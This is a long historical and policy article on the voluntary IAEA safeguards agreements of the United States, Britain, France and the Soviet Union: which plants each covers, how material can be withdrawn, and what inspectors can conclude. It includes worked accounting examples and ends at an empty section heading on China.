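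Johnson offered to share the inconvenience of inspections, but his offer did not change the military difference between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. The United States would go on making nuclear weapons, and Johnson put no limit on what it could do with uranium from a civilian plant.

Accounts differ on how much the American and British offers helped. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls them "instrumental" in winning over the main industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed their importance. In *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988), von Baeckmann, an IAEA adviser, more modestly calls them an "additional inducement" for certain countries. Bunn's account of how the deadlock ended does not mention the offer. It focuses on Euratom, whose members signed the treaty but put off ratifying it until the IAEA had agreed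 to inspection rules they could accept.

Canada's position at the September meeting is probably the best evidence that the offer mattered, because its representative stated the condition in private, before Johnson made the offer, and had no policy to defend afterwards. The offer seems to have removed one serious objection, and the wording on Euratom removed another. The United States and the Soviet Union presented an agreed text in Geneva on 18 January 1968, less than seven weeks after Johnson spoke.

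### Australia's answer to the cost

The offer would have been expensive for the IAEA to carry out in full. After the NPT came into force in 1970, a committee of nearly 50 governments met in Vienna to draw up the inspection rules. It realised that the United States and Britain had about as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear-weapon states put together, and that inspecting all of them would double the safeguards budget. The IAEA's members fund its budget, so the countries that had asked for equal treatment would have had to pay part of the increase.

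Australia proposed full inspections only at American and British plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition, with something less at the rest. Italy, Japan and West Germany supported this, which fits their earlier complaints. A Japanese fuel company cared about inspections at an American fuel plant that might bid for the same contract, but had little reason to care whether inspectors visited an old research reactor at an American university.

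Australia and several other countries still wanted every eligible plant to share the burden, with those not fully inspected at least sending the IAEA their designs, keeping records and submitting accounts. This time the IAEA objected, because it feared the paperwork would overwhelm its staff. The negotiators therefore put these lighter requirements in a protocol to the American agreement and made them optional too, so the IAEA could apply them to as many eligible plants as it liked, or to none.

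According to von Baeckmann, governments originally expected the IAEA to spend between a fifth and a third of the effort needed to inspect the nuclear-weapon states fully. It never reached even that level. The Australian plan suited an offer meant to share out a commercial burden, but it would be a poor way to look for missing uranium, because anyone planning to divert uranium would use a plant that was neither new nor competitive.

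The IAEA's board approved the American agreement by consensus in September 1976, after the director general promised to follow Australia's criteria. The two sides signed it in Vienna on 18 November 1977. The Senate consented unanimously in July 1980, and the agreement came into force that December, thirteen years after the speech.

### How INFCIRC/288 works

The IAEA published the agreement as INFCIRC/288. Most of its articles follow INFCIRC/153, the model for non-nuclear-weapon states. The main differences are in which plants it covers and how material leaves safeguards.

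Under Article 1(b), the United States first lists the facilities on its territory that are not associated with activities of direct national security significance. The agreement does not define that phrase, so the United States decides what it means and can add or remove plants "as it deems appropriate". A steering group under the State Department settles policy, and Houck notes that the Defense Department sits on it to decide on changes to the list. White-Horton and Lane write in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* that the secretary of state also submits updated lists to Congress for review.

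By 1985 the list covered about 250 facilities, including every commercial power reactor and about 80 research and test reactors and critical assemblies (small experimental set-ups for studying chain reactions). It also included every commercial fuel-cycle plant except those that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. The government kept the gaseous diffusion plants off the list because of their direct national security significance, although they were part of the commercial fuel industry that Johnson had promised to open.

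Under Article 2(b) the IAEA then selects the plants it wants to inspect. It can choose any number, and the United States has no veto. But Article 2(c) requires the IAEA to take account of the government's duty to treat similar American companies alike, so it can't keep inspectors at one company's factory for years and leave a rival alone. Only material in the selected plants comes under safeguards, and the other listed plants don't have to send the IAEA anything.

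Article 3(c) requires inspectors to use the same procedures as at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. Without this rule, the offer would have been worthless to German and Japanese companies, since a token visit to an American factory would have placed almost no burden on their competitor. The same limits on routine inspection also apply, such as the maximum of 50 inspector-days a year for a power reactor.

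The United States can remove material in two ways:

- **Article 12** lets it withdraw material from a selected plant and send it to a site that is not on the list. It must notify the IAEA in advance, and safeguards end when the material leaves.
- **Article 34** lets it take the whole plant off the list. If the IAEA is inspecting the plant, the notice must give the date and the quantity and composition of the material inside. "In exceptional circumstances" the United States can remove the plant without any advance notice.

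Neither article sets a minimum notice period or requires a reason, and the agreement does not define what counts as exceptional. Unlike a non-nuclear-weapon state that withdraws submarine fuel, the United States does not have to keep reporting on what it has withdrawn.

A shipment to another listed plant does not need an Article 12 notice. But if the IAEA has not selected the second plant, the material is no longer inspected once it arrives. The first plant's accounts would show that it had left.

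Under Article 28 of the American agreement, inspectors therefore look for withdrawals of nuclear material "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", rather than for diversion to nuclear explosives. If the United States moved uranium from a selected fuel plant to a weapons factory, it would break the agreement only if it failed to give notice.

Other governments learn very little about the results. The IAEA reports its findings for each plant to the United States. It can give its board specific information where necessary, but it cannot publish even a summary of the material under safeguards unless the board approves and the United States consents.

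### One fuel plant from listing to exit

The Exxon Nuclear Company's factory at Richland, Washington, was one of the first plants the IAEA selected. It made low-enriched uranium fuel for power reactors. The dates and inspection details below are real, but the quantities of uranium are invented to show how the accounting works.

When the agreement came into force in December 1980, the United States gave the IAEA its list of plants. At that point the IAEA could conclude only that the American government did not associate those plants with national security work.

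The IAEA selected Richland in February 1981. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IAEA Safeguards* explains that a selected plant has to fill in a questionnaire about its layout and the flow of material through it, and that the answers become the basis for a detailed inspection plan called a facility attachment. The agreement sets a target of 90 days for completing the attachment, but Richland's took about a year. In the meantime, the plant reported its stock and inspectors made ad hoc visits to check the report. From these visits, they could conclude that the declared uranium was there when they measured it.

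The facility attachment came into force in early 1982, and routine inspections followed. Inspectors checked the plant's full inventory once a year, which took 34 inspector-days on average, and made shorter visits about every two months. They weighed cylinders of uranium hexafluoride gas, measured the uranium's enrichment through the cylinder wall, took samples of fuel pellets for the IAEA's laboratory, and scanned finished fuel rods.

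Suppose the plant starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3 percent. It receives 400 tonnes and ships 395 tonnes as fuel. During the year the United States also notifies the IAEA that it is withdrawing 5 tonnes.

book stock = 100 + 400 − 395 − 5 = 100 tonnes

Inspectors find 99.9 tonnes. The missing 0.1 tonnes contains 3 kg of uranium-235, far below the 75 kg that counts as a significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA reports that amount as unaccounted for, states its margin of error, and concludes that there was no improper withdrawal.

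But the 5 tonnes contained 150 kg of uranium-235, or two significant quantities. An enrichment plant whose waste contained 0.25 percent uranium-235 could turn them into about 150 kg of weapons-grade uranium, more than five significant quantities. The IAEA would know how much had left the factory but have no right to follow it. In Germany, the same shipment to an undisclosed site would be a serious breach.

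In November 1983 the IAEA ended full inspections at Richland and moved the plant to the protocol. The plant still had to keep records and send accounts to the IAEA, and inspectors could visit to check its design, but they no longer measured the uranium. The IAEA could therefore check whether the plant's figures were consistent, but not whether a drum listed in them was full, empty or missing.

Richland never left the list, and in 2020, under a different owner, it was still sending accounts to the IAEA. If the government had wanted the plant for defence work while it was under the protocol, it would have had to give the IAEA only the plant's name and the date of removal. If it had taken the plant off the list in 1982, during full inspections, it would also have had to describe the uranium inside. With enough warning, inspectors might have measured the uranium one last time, but no article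 guarantees them a closing inventory.

| Stage | What the IAEA receives | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | The plant's name | The United States does not associate it with national security work |
| Selected | Design details, a first stock report, ad hoc visits | The declared uranium was present when measured |
| Facility attachment in force | Regular accounts and routine inspections | The uranium stayed in the plant or left as the agreement allows, within measurement error |
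| Moved to the protocol | Accounts and design visits | The plant's figures are consistent |
| Off the list | Nothing further | Nothing about later use |

### The first ten years

The first US list had more than 200 facilities. Along with Richland, the IAEA selected two power reactors in 1981, Rancho Seco in California and Trojan in Oregon, partly because they were in the same general area, so inspectors could combine trips. In 1983 it replaced these three plants with a Combustion Engineering fuel factory in Connecticut and two reactors that used its fuel, in Arkansas and California.

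The IAEA continued to rotate its inspections this way until 1988, choosing a different fuel plant and two reactors about every two years. By the end of 1984, every commercial plant that made fuel for American power reactors was under either full inspection or the protocol. Rotation was fair to the companies, but it interrupted the IAEA's knowledge of each plant.

White-Horton and Lane count 209 inspections between 1981 and 1990 at 14 facilities: six power stations, six fuel plants, a store and a centrifuge plant. About 250 facilities were on the list, so roughly one in eighteen was inspected over the ten years. Houck puts the total effort in the first years at about 100 inspector-days a year, the normal workload of two inspectors.

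The IAEA made one of its smallest selections to meet an earlier safeguards commitment. The United States already had about 2 kg of plutonium under safeguards through an agreement with Japan and the IAEA. INFCIRC/288 suspended earlier agreements of this kind, but Article 22 required the new inspections to cover at least as much material of the same type. The IAEA therefore selected a store at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois in August 1981, and inspectors visited twice a year until the plutonium left the country in 1984.

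The inspections did at least test the fears of 1967. Exxon estimated that they added about 0.1 percent to the cost of making fuel. It started its annual stocktaking just before a normal weekend shutdown, and the inspectors worked through the night and the weekend so that production could restart on time. The Rancho Seco reactor averaged 20 inspector-days a year and the Trojan reactor 25, well below the permitted 50. One irritation was that American customs officers held up the IAEA's equipment until somebody found a 1957 regulation that exempted it.

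Houck concluded that inspectors could work in commercial plants without unduly disrupting them or exposing trade secrets. The cost figure is encouraging, but it comes from a single cooperative company, and Houck worked for the government agency that had paid Exxon to write up its experience. The claim about secrets is harder to check, since a company might never find out that a competitor had learned them. In any case, the evidence came years after West Germany and Japan had accepted inspections of their own.

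The centrifuge plant fit Australia's idea better than any fuel factory did. The Department of Energy was building it at Portsmouth, Ohio, to enrich uranium with a newer technology that European companies and Japan were also developing. The United States added the plant to the list in July 1983, before installing any centrifuges, and the IAEA selected it the next month. The two sides agreed that the rotation rule need not apply, because it existed to keep competition fair among American companies.

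Inspectors at an enrichment plant need to know that it is not making highly enriched uranium, but the owner does not want them to study the machines. Six countries with an interest in centrifuges, including the United States, Japan and West Germany, had worked out a solution with the IAEA and Euratom. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls, look around, and monitor radiation for signs of high enrichment, under rules that protected the design. At Portsmouth, they made a limited number of these visits unannounced.

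The Department of Energy cancelled the project in June 1985. It removed the nuclear material the following month, and the United States then took the plant off the list. The IAEA had followed Portsmouth for the two years it was on the list, but the plant had never begun routine operation. The older diffusion plants remained closed to inspectors throughout that time.

### The exclusion in the additional protocol

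The American additional protocol, approved by the Senate in March 2004 and in force since 2009, also contains Johnson's exclusion for national security. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Changes To Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008), companies must file the model protocol's extra reports on mines, research, equipment and exports, even for sites that were never on the eligible list. Inspectors can ask to visit these sites, but they have short-notice access to every building only at plants that the IAEA has selected.

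The government could not protect its military work only by keeping plants off a list, because the protocol covers individual laboratories, workshops and documents. The protocol therefore excludes any location, information or activity that the government considers to be of direct national security significance. White-Horton and Lane describe a rule that also covers places and information associated with such activities. The United States decides in each case. The model protocol for non-nuclear-weapon states has no equivalent exclusion.

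A company might make centrifuge parts for a commercial enrichment plant in one workshop and parts for naval reactors in the next. It would report the first workshop, and the government could leave out the second. If inspectors asked to see the commercial workshop, the company might have to protect what was next door. According to the commission, the company's staff can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off data displays. In exceptional cases, they can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

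Inspectors can take environmental samples only where the US government specifically authorises it. In the United States, traces of highly enriched uranium that would be suspicious elsewhere might come from legal weapons or submarine work, and they might reveal details that the government wants to keep secret.

This makes it very difficult to use the protocol to look for undeclared activities. If inspectors in Japan found a centrifuge workshop missing from the government's declaration, they would have good reason to suspect a violation. An American workshop might be missing because the government had lawfully excluded it, and the IAEA would have no way to find out whether it had.

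The export reports are more useful. If an American company reports shipping enrichment equipment to a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can check whether that country has declared the equipment. The United States can therefore help inspectors find secret military work in other countries while keeping its own secret.

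## Britain and France: civilian plants under two inspectorates

The United States dealt only with the IAEA's inspectors. Britain and France also belonged to Euratom (Britain from 1973 to 2020), whose safeguards covered all their civilian uranium and plutonium. The IAEA inspected only what it selected from each government's offer. Britain offered everything except what it withheld for national security, while France chose what to offer.

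### The British offer

Frederick Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, announced the British offer in the House of Commons on 4 December 1967, two days after President Johnson's speech. According to Hansard (1967), he said that once safeguards applied in non-nuclear-weapon states under the new treaty, Britain would accept similar ones, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". When a member asked him to name the plants, Mulley said that would have to come later. He also thought France was unlikely to make a similar promise.

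Britain signed an agreement with Euratom and the IAEA on 6 September 1976, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/263. When it took effect on 14 August 1978, Britain became the first nuclear-weapon state with a voluntary offer agreement in force, according to *BREXATOM* (2019). The American agreement took effect more than two years later.

Like the American agreement, the British one covered everything except what the government excluded for national security. Britain gave the IAEA a list of its civilian plants, and the agency designated the ones it wanted to inspect. The UK government's *Euratom exit factsheet*, written before Britain left, says that every plant on the list supplied accounts and basic design information through Euratom, whether or not the IAEA had designated it. In the United States, a listed plant sends nothing unless the IAEA has selected it.

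These accounts gave the IAEA information on British civilian material well beyond the plants it visited. If an undesignated plant reported sending 10 kg of plutonium to a designated store, IAEA inspectors at the store could check that 10 kg had arrived. Only Euratom's inspectors could check what remained at the plant that sent it.

The IAEA put its effort where the material was most useful for weapons. Its designated plants included the stores at Sellafield, in north-west England, that held plutonium separated from spent fuel, and the centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst, near Liverpool.

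### Joint teams

With two inspectorates in one plant, the operator might have had to stop work twice for the same measurement. To avoid this, Euratom and the IAEA planned to send joint teams to enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and plants with significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) describes how the teams would work in Britain:

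- Nobody was in charge. The team divided up the work itself, although requests to the operator normally went through the Euratom inspector.
- Any member could do a job that needed one person. A job that needed more required someone from each organisation.
- The team put one agreed seal on a container instead of two. Each organisation could still analyse its own samples.
- Both received identical copies of all the data, so that each could reach its own conclusion.

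The draft also estimates how much inspection each type of plant would need. A plant that reprocessed fast-reactor fuel containing 1,000 kg of plutonium a year would need 670 inspector-days from Euratom and 630 from the IAEA. A factory making fuel from 300 kg of plutonium a year would need 530 from Euratom and 500 from the IAEA. An ordinary power station would need about 50 from each. A single large plutonium plant in Britain would have taken about six times the effort that the IAEA devoted each year to the whole United States in the early 1980s.

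The IAEA gave up some independence for this efficiency. When a Euratom inspector took a reading alone, the IAEA had to rely on an employee of an organisation to which Britain belonged. But the inspector worked for the Commission and had little reason to help Britain hide plutonium. The arrangement was weaker than a full IAEA inspection but much stronger than relying on British officials.

### What Britain withdrew

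Under Article 14 of the agreement, Britain could withdraw material for national security reasons if it gave advance notice. The energy minister, Michael Spicer, told Parliament that ten days' notice was normal (Hansard, 1989). The American agreement sets no minimum notice period.

The notices went to the inspectors, and for years the public learned almost nothing about them. In another answer in Hansard (1989), Spicer said that some material had left temporarily for processing in unsafeguarded plants and that some had left for good. He thought giving details would be against the public interest. In Hansard (1990), another minister refused to say even how many withdrawals there had been or whether they involved plutonium, explaining that the IAEA and Euratom received the details in strict confidence.

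Llew Smith, a Labour member of Parliament, learned more by asking repeatedly. In January 1994 the government told him that it had given 571 notices since May 1979, according to Hansard's *Safeguards agreement*. Only 46 dated from 1990 or later (Hansard 1993), so the government had sent about 50 a year during the 1980s. By July 1998 the total had reached 591 (Hansard 1998).

Ministers said that "the majority" of these 571 notices fell into two groups. In one, civilian material went to a Ministry of Defence site for processing and then came back. In the other, the ministry kept small amounts for research or analysis, or depleted uranium for shielding radioactive sources. That could leave as many as 285 notices unexplained.

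Smith then asked about plutonium and was told that 70 notices had involved it (Hansard, 1994). Some covered small samples, and the rest were for exchanges between the civilian and military stocks, with no net transfer of plutonium out of safeguards.

That reply covers the quantity of plutonium but not its quality. If the armed forces borrowed 10 kg that was well suited to weapons and returned 10 kg that was less suitable, the net transfer would be zero, but they would still have gained. The answer neither shows that Britain did this nor rules it out. The inspectors could have measured what came back, but they could not follow the plutonium while it was away.

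The government announced in its *Strategic Defence Review* (1998) that it would stop withdrawing material from safeguards for use in nuclear weapons. It also published the size of its military stocks for the first time: 21.9 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, 7.6 tonnes of plutonium and 15,000 tonnes of uranium in other forms. In the IAEA's *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1998), Britain told other governments that it would withdraw only small quantities of material unsuitable for explosives, and would publish the details. It kept its legal right to withdraw more.

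In July 2000 ministers placed tables of past withdrawals in the House of Commons library, broken down by year, material and quantity (Hansard (2000)). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, now publishes yearly statements, which ONR's *Withdrawal from safeguards* collects. Some of the entries are:

| Statement | Material withdrawn | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ONR, 2018 | 1.6 g of highly enriched uranium | Radiation detectors |
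| ONR, 2018 | 516 kg of depleted uranium | Shielding containers |
| ONR, 2022 | 43.85 g of plutonium | Analysis or research |
| ONR, 2024 | 586 kg of depleted uranium | Shielding containers |
| ONR, 2025 | 5 g of uranium | Analysis |
| ONR, 2025 | 408 kg of depleted uranium | Shielding containers |

The depleted uranium makes up nearly all the weight, but it cannot sustain a chain reaction. It also leaves safeguards only temporarily, because defence sites borrow the containers while they replace spent radioactive sources. The 43.85 g of plutonium is about 0.5% of a significant quantity. ONR says the armed forces get these specialist materials from civilian suppliers because no plant outside safeguards has them in the right form and amount.

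The number of notices is a poor guide to their military significance. Britain gave 29 in 2025, more than it gave between January 1994 and July 1998, but they covered almost nothing of military value. One notice in the 1980s could have covered more plutonium than all the notices of the past decade. The old total of 591 is therefore much less informative than the recent statements, which list the weight and use of the material.

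The 1998 promise is a policy, and a later government could drop it without breaking the safeguards agreement, though it would have to notify the IAEA. If that government also kept publishing the yearly statements, the public would be able to see a large withdrawal of plutonium.

### After Euratom

When Britain left the European Union, it also left Euratom, which was a party to INFCIRC/263, so it needed its own agreement with the IAEA. The two signed one on 7 June 2018, along with an additional protocol. The IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), or INFCIRC/951, took effect at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, when the old agreement ended.

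Article 1 of the new agreement still covers all nuclear material in British plants, apart from exclusions "for national security reasons only". Britain can remove a plant from the list for the same reason, and must still give notice under Article 14 before withdrawing material. The IAEA still designates which plants to inspect. Either side can end the agreement on six months' notice if, after consultation, it considers that the agreement can no longer serve its purpose.

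The big change is at the plants that the IAEA does not designate. Euratom used to inspect these as well, but now the ONR does. According to the ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, it also sends the IAEA the accounts and design information for every plant that Britain offers.

A defence minister told Parliament in 2000 that Euratom inspectors were at Sellafield almost continuously and visited the Springfields fuel factory every week (Hansard, 2000). Britain has since lost those inspections. If the IAEA does not designate a factory like Springfields today, only staff from a British regulator routinely count its uranium.

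In *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, Södersten (2019) judged that leaving Euratom would reduce safeguards in Britain, but she still preferred a complete exit to leaving the EU while staying in Euratom. David Lowry, a longtime critic of British nuclear policy, objected to the national regulator's new role. He recalls in *Britain continues to make a mockery of non-proliferation* that he warned a parliamentary committee it would increase suspicion among other NPT members.

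Britain had committed to making its national system as effective and as broad as Euratom's. It may well have done so in the technical sense, since British inspectors can measure nuclear material as accurately as anyone else. But an outside inspectorate is useful because other governments don't have to trust the government it inspects, and the ONR can't offer them that. The ONR describes the withdrawals covered by its statements as ones it has approved, which puts it on the British side of any dispute over whether a withdrawal was proper.

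Britain's departure from Euratom had less effect on oversight of the most dangerous material. The IAEA was already inspecting the Sellafield plutonium stores and the Capenhurst enrichment plant, and the new agreement lets it continue. Oversight was reduced mainly at plants with less sensitive material, where Euratom had been the only outside inspector.

Leaving Euratom also created a new restriction on some British material. In December 2020, Britain and Euratom agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear energy. The text, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2020), bars the use of nuclear material that one side supplies to the other under the agreement for "any military purpose", which covers submarine fuel as well as weapons. Article 14 would let Britain withdraw European uranium for its navy by notifying the IAEA, but using it that way would break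 the agreement with Euratom.

### The French agreement

France at first refused IAEA inspections altogether. During the NPT negotiations, its ambassador said that France would not sign the treaty or accept IAEA safeguards on its own plants, but did not object to others signing or to other nuclear-weapon states accepting safeguards. *Pages 69-70 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023) describes the American telegram that reported this.

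By May 1975 France was willing to negotiate. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)519* (1977) states that France's main condition was that the agreement have no effect, direct or indirect, on any material France had not explicitly decided to submit. The Commission proposed to include this condition in its negotiating instructions, which also specified that the agreement must not change how Euratom inspected the rest of France's material.

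France signed the agreement, INFCIRC/290, in July 1978, and the government sent it to the Senate in October 1980. In the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord entre la France* (1980), ministers explained that France needed the agreement for trade. Some countries that exported uranium or nuclear equipment required every customer, including countries with nuclear weapons, to accept international inspections, in some cases by the IAEA. France could not accept those terms without a legal way to admit the agency's inspectors.

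Britain had made its offer to persuade other countries to join the NPT, but France had not joined the treaty itself. The two texts reflect this difference:

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | All nuclear material in British plants, apart from national security exclusions | Only material that France designates |
| Reason for withdrawing material | National security | No reason required |
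| Aim given in the preamble | To show other states that inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage | To encourage more states to accept safeguards |
| What the IAEA verifies | Material has not left civilian use, except as the agreement allows | The same |

The first difference affects what the IAEA can infer when a plant is missing from the list. If a British civilian plant is missing, the government should have a national security reason, because the agreement permits no other. A French civilian plant might be missing because France has never put any material there under the agreement, so the IAEA can't infer anything about military work from its absence.

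Suppose a French plant holds 100 tonnes of civilian uranium. A foreign supplier sold France 30 tonnes on condition that the IAEA could inspect it, and France bought the other 70 without that condition. Euratom's inspectors account for all 100 tonnes, but the IAEA's agreement covers only the 30 that France designates. If France later assigns 20 of the unrestricted tonnes to its weapons programme, Euratom's accounts will change, but the IAEA's may still balance.

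Where the IAEA does inspect, it has substantial powers. Under Article 78 of the French text published by the IAEA, the agency chooses plants from France's list, and the unselected ones still have to send it information. At a selected plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the agreement limits routine inspections by a formula:

maximum inspector-days a year = 30 × √(kilograms of plutonium, or the equivalent in uranium)

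For 1,000 kg of plutonium, this comes to about 950 inspector-days. Inspectors at such a plant need to give only 24 hours' notice of a routine visit and can make some visits without warning. So France accepted serious inspections, but only of material it had chosen to submit.

France's 1978 safeguards agreement took effect in September 1981. A British record from May 1991, described in *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023), shows France preparing to require its customers to put all their peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards. Its existing dealings with India and Pakistan were an obstacle. France joined the NPT in 1992, but it kept the agreement and its right to choose what the IAEA sees.

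### Marcoule

Civilian and military work were closely mixed at Marcoule, a nuclear site in southern France. Its G2 and G3 reactors made plutonium for French weapons and supplied electricity to the national grid. UP1, a reprocessing plant on the same site, separated plutonium for the armed forces and later also took fuel from civilian power stations.

The rules divide a site like this by material and by part of a plant, because inspectors could hardly treat the whole site as either civilian or military. Under the 1978 agreement, France could list a single store or workshop and leave out the building next door. If a design was especially sensitive, France could insist that IAEA staff read the plans on French or Commission premises. In exceptional circumstances, it could ask for major limits on inspectors' access. The three parties would then have to agree on another way for the IAEA to do its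 work, and the agency's director general would report the arrangement to the board.

Euratom's position was different because France could not exclude civilian fuel from Euratom inspections. When UP1 handled civilian fuel, Euratom could claim the right to inspect it, but Article 84 exempted the plutonium separated for weapons.

Britain similarly divided some of its mixed civilian and military work. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that the reactors at Calder Hall, beside Sellafield, and Chapelcross, in Scotland, made material for the defence programme as well as electricity. In April 1995 Britain announced that it had stopped producing fissile material for explosives, and Calder Hall came under Euratom safeguards the next year. Chapelcross stayed outside because it still made tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. But from 1998 Sellafield reprocessed Chapelcross's spent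 fuel under Euratom safeguards. Inspectors could then account for the plutonium recovered from the fuel, although they had not been able to monitor the reactors that made it.

### The charge that civilian programmes served military ones

Critics have long argued that civilian nuclear power supplied weapons programmes or gave them cover. *The UK's role in nuclear proliferation* (Lowry, 2013) quotes the former energy minister Tony Benn as saying that officials had told him atomic energy was "cheap, safe and peaceful", though he had come to believe it was none of these. Lowry also criticises exports, arguing that British civilian technology had played a part in weapons programmes abroad, including North Korea's.

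In the early decades, British nuclear power stations did supply plutonium for weapons. The government itself says that Calder Hall and Chapelcross served both civilian and military purposes. It is harder to establish whether plutonium moved from civilian power stations to weapons after safeguards began. Ministers said in 1994 that there had been no net transfer out of safeguards, and since 1998 they have promised to make no withdrawals for weapons. The yearly statements are consistent with that promise. The 1994 statement is harder to check because it depends on government totals and does not describe the quality of the plutonium exchanged.

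An investigator also could not use Britain's military records to rule out a transfer of a few dozen kilograms of civilian plutonium to the military stockpile. *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, the government's historical account of its military plutonium, reported that the stockpile was 0.29 tonnes larger than the records suggested it should be. The government considered this reasonable because the account covered a long period and few records survived from the early years. The difference was only about 1.7 percent of the plutonium acquired, but it equals 36 significant quantities. Old measurement errors could easily explain it, so it does not show that civilian plutonium entered the stockpile.

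The French government, by contrast, told the Sénat that the agreement would not hinder its military programmes, which would use France's own resources and material free of any peaceful-use commitment. It promised to respect the conditions on imported uranium, and the IAEA could check that it did. But imported uranium can help a weapons programme without being used in it. If France runs a power station on 30 tonnes of safeguarded foreign uranium, it can keep 30 tonnes of its own unrestricted uranium for the armed forces, and all the safeguarded uranium will still be in peaceful use.

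## The Soviet Union and China: offers of a few facilities

By the end of 1981 the United States, Britain and France had agreements that let IAEA inspectors into civilian plants, but the Soviet Union and China had none. The Soviet Union announced an offer in 1982 and China did in 1985. Both offers covered only "some" of their civilian plants, while the American offer covered every plant without direct national security significance.

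### Soviet distrust of inspectors

The Soviet Union was open to inspection at first. In *Verification*, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), who both worked for the Soviet Foreign Ministry, trace its policy back to the 1920s. In March 1928 the Soviet government proposed a disarmament treaty that would have sent inspectors to any country reasonably suspected of breaking its promises. Most Western states rejected it the next year. The American government had already told its delegates that the United States would not tolerate inspection by foreigners.

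After 1945 the two countries more or less swapped positions. The United States had atomic bombs and wanted inspections, and the Soviet Union was trying to catch up. Soviet leaders opposed the American plan for international control of nuclear research because they thought it would preserve the American lead. In 1955 they rejected President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal, which would have let each side photograph the other from the air, saying the United States would use the pictures to aim its weapons. They wanted disarmament to come first, arguing that inspectors who arrived before it began would only be collecting intelligence. Kokeyev and Androsov, writing when Soviet officials could criticise past policy, admit that this distrust grew into "a stable bias against on-site inspection".

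The bias did not apply to inspections of other countries. The Soviet Union was among the first states to ratify the IAEA's statute in 1957, and in March 1966 it said it was ready to consider using the agency's safeguards to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. It then demanded IAEA inspectors for West Germany throughout the NPT negotiations while refusing them for itself, and the final treaty allowed it to do both.

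### The offer of 1982

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, announced the change at a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament. An American diplomatic cable of 30 June 1982, published by the CIA as *Response to USA Institute on Proposed Arms Control Topics* (1982), welcomed his statement that the Soviet Union would put "part of" its civilian plants under IAEA control. The cable dates the speech to 15 May, which must be a mistake because the session opened on 7 June, according to the UN General Assembly's *Record of meeting held on 7 June 1982* (1982).

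The Soviet government explained its offer in a memorandum, *Averting the growing nuclear threat and curbing the arms race*, which the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva circulated in August 1982. The government said that many non-nuclear countries had suggested the nuclear powers also put some of their peaceful installations under IAEA control. It was prepared to meet their wishes "as an act of goodwill" by offering several power stations and some research reactors.

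The inspection offer takes up one paragraph of a long memorandum, much of which accuses the United States of seeking military superiority. The memorandum also publicises a promise by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, never to use nuclear weapons first. The offer was therefore part of a campaign to make the Soviet Union look like the more peaceful superpower, but it was more concrete than most of that campaign because other governments could later check whether any inspectors had been let in.

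The Soviet offer of inspections came from Brezhnev's government, which still distrusted inspectors in general but evidently thought that a few at power stations would do no harm. The Soviet Union and the IAEA signed their agreement on 21 February 1985, less than three weeks before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The agreement was therefore too early to reflect the policies of Gorbachev's government, which later accepted far more intrusive inspections of Soviet weapons. In the preface to Kokeyev and Androsov's study, Jayantha Dhanapala, who directed the UN institute that published it, places the dramatic change in Soviet policy after 1985.

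### What the Soviet agreement covered

The agreement took effect on 10 June 1985, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/327, *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985). Article 1 applies safeguards only to material in peaceful facilities "to be designated by the Soviet Union". Like France, the Soviet Union could leave a purely civilian plant off its list without giving a reason, whereas the United States could leave off only plants it considered relevant to national security.

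The Soviet offer also mentioned fewer kinds of plant. The American list included fuel factories and, for two years, a centrifuge enrichment plant. The Soviet preamble names only power stations and research reactors, not enrichment, fuel-making or reprocessing plants.

Suppose a Soviet power station under inspection sends away 20 tonnes of spent fuel that is 1 percent plutonium:

plutonium in the shipment = 20,000 kg × 0.01 = 200 kg, or 25 significant quantities

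Inspectors could count the fuel assemblies as they left. If the assemblies went to a reprocessing plant that was not on the list, the Soviet Union would notify the IAEA under Article 12 and safeguards on them would end. Like the United States, it would not have to give a reason. The IAEA would have a good record of fuel leaving the station but would not know what happened to the plutonium.

Article 6 encourages the IAEA to concentrate on the stages where material could readily be turned into weapons, and to do as little as possible elsewhere. This makes sense in a country that has opened its whole fuel cycle. It looks a little odd in the Soviet case, because the kinds of facilities on offer did not include the plants that separated plutonium and enriched uranium.

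As in the United States, inspectors had to follow the same procedures as at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. Under the agreement, they also had to work towards better inspection techniques, which they could then use at reactors of the same type in those states.

The first inspections took place in August 1985, six months after the signing. In the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Eighth Meeting* (1985), the Soviet delegate, Petrovsky, said that his government had shown "maximum flexibility" about which inspectors could come and how much inspecting they needed to do, and that good cooperation had made the preparations much shorter than usual. According to the IAEA, the Soviet Union was also paying for an exercise in which new inspectors practised auditing records and measuring fuel at a power station.

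In the same speech Petrovsky argued that the IAEA had limited resources and should make its safeguards more effective in "near nuclear" countries, particularly those outside the NPT. This was a reasonable view, but also an argument against spending much time in the Soviet Union, because inspecting Soviet power stations would leave inspectors less time for countries such as Pakistan and South Africa.

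### China's announcement

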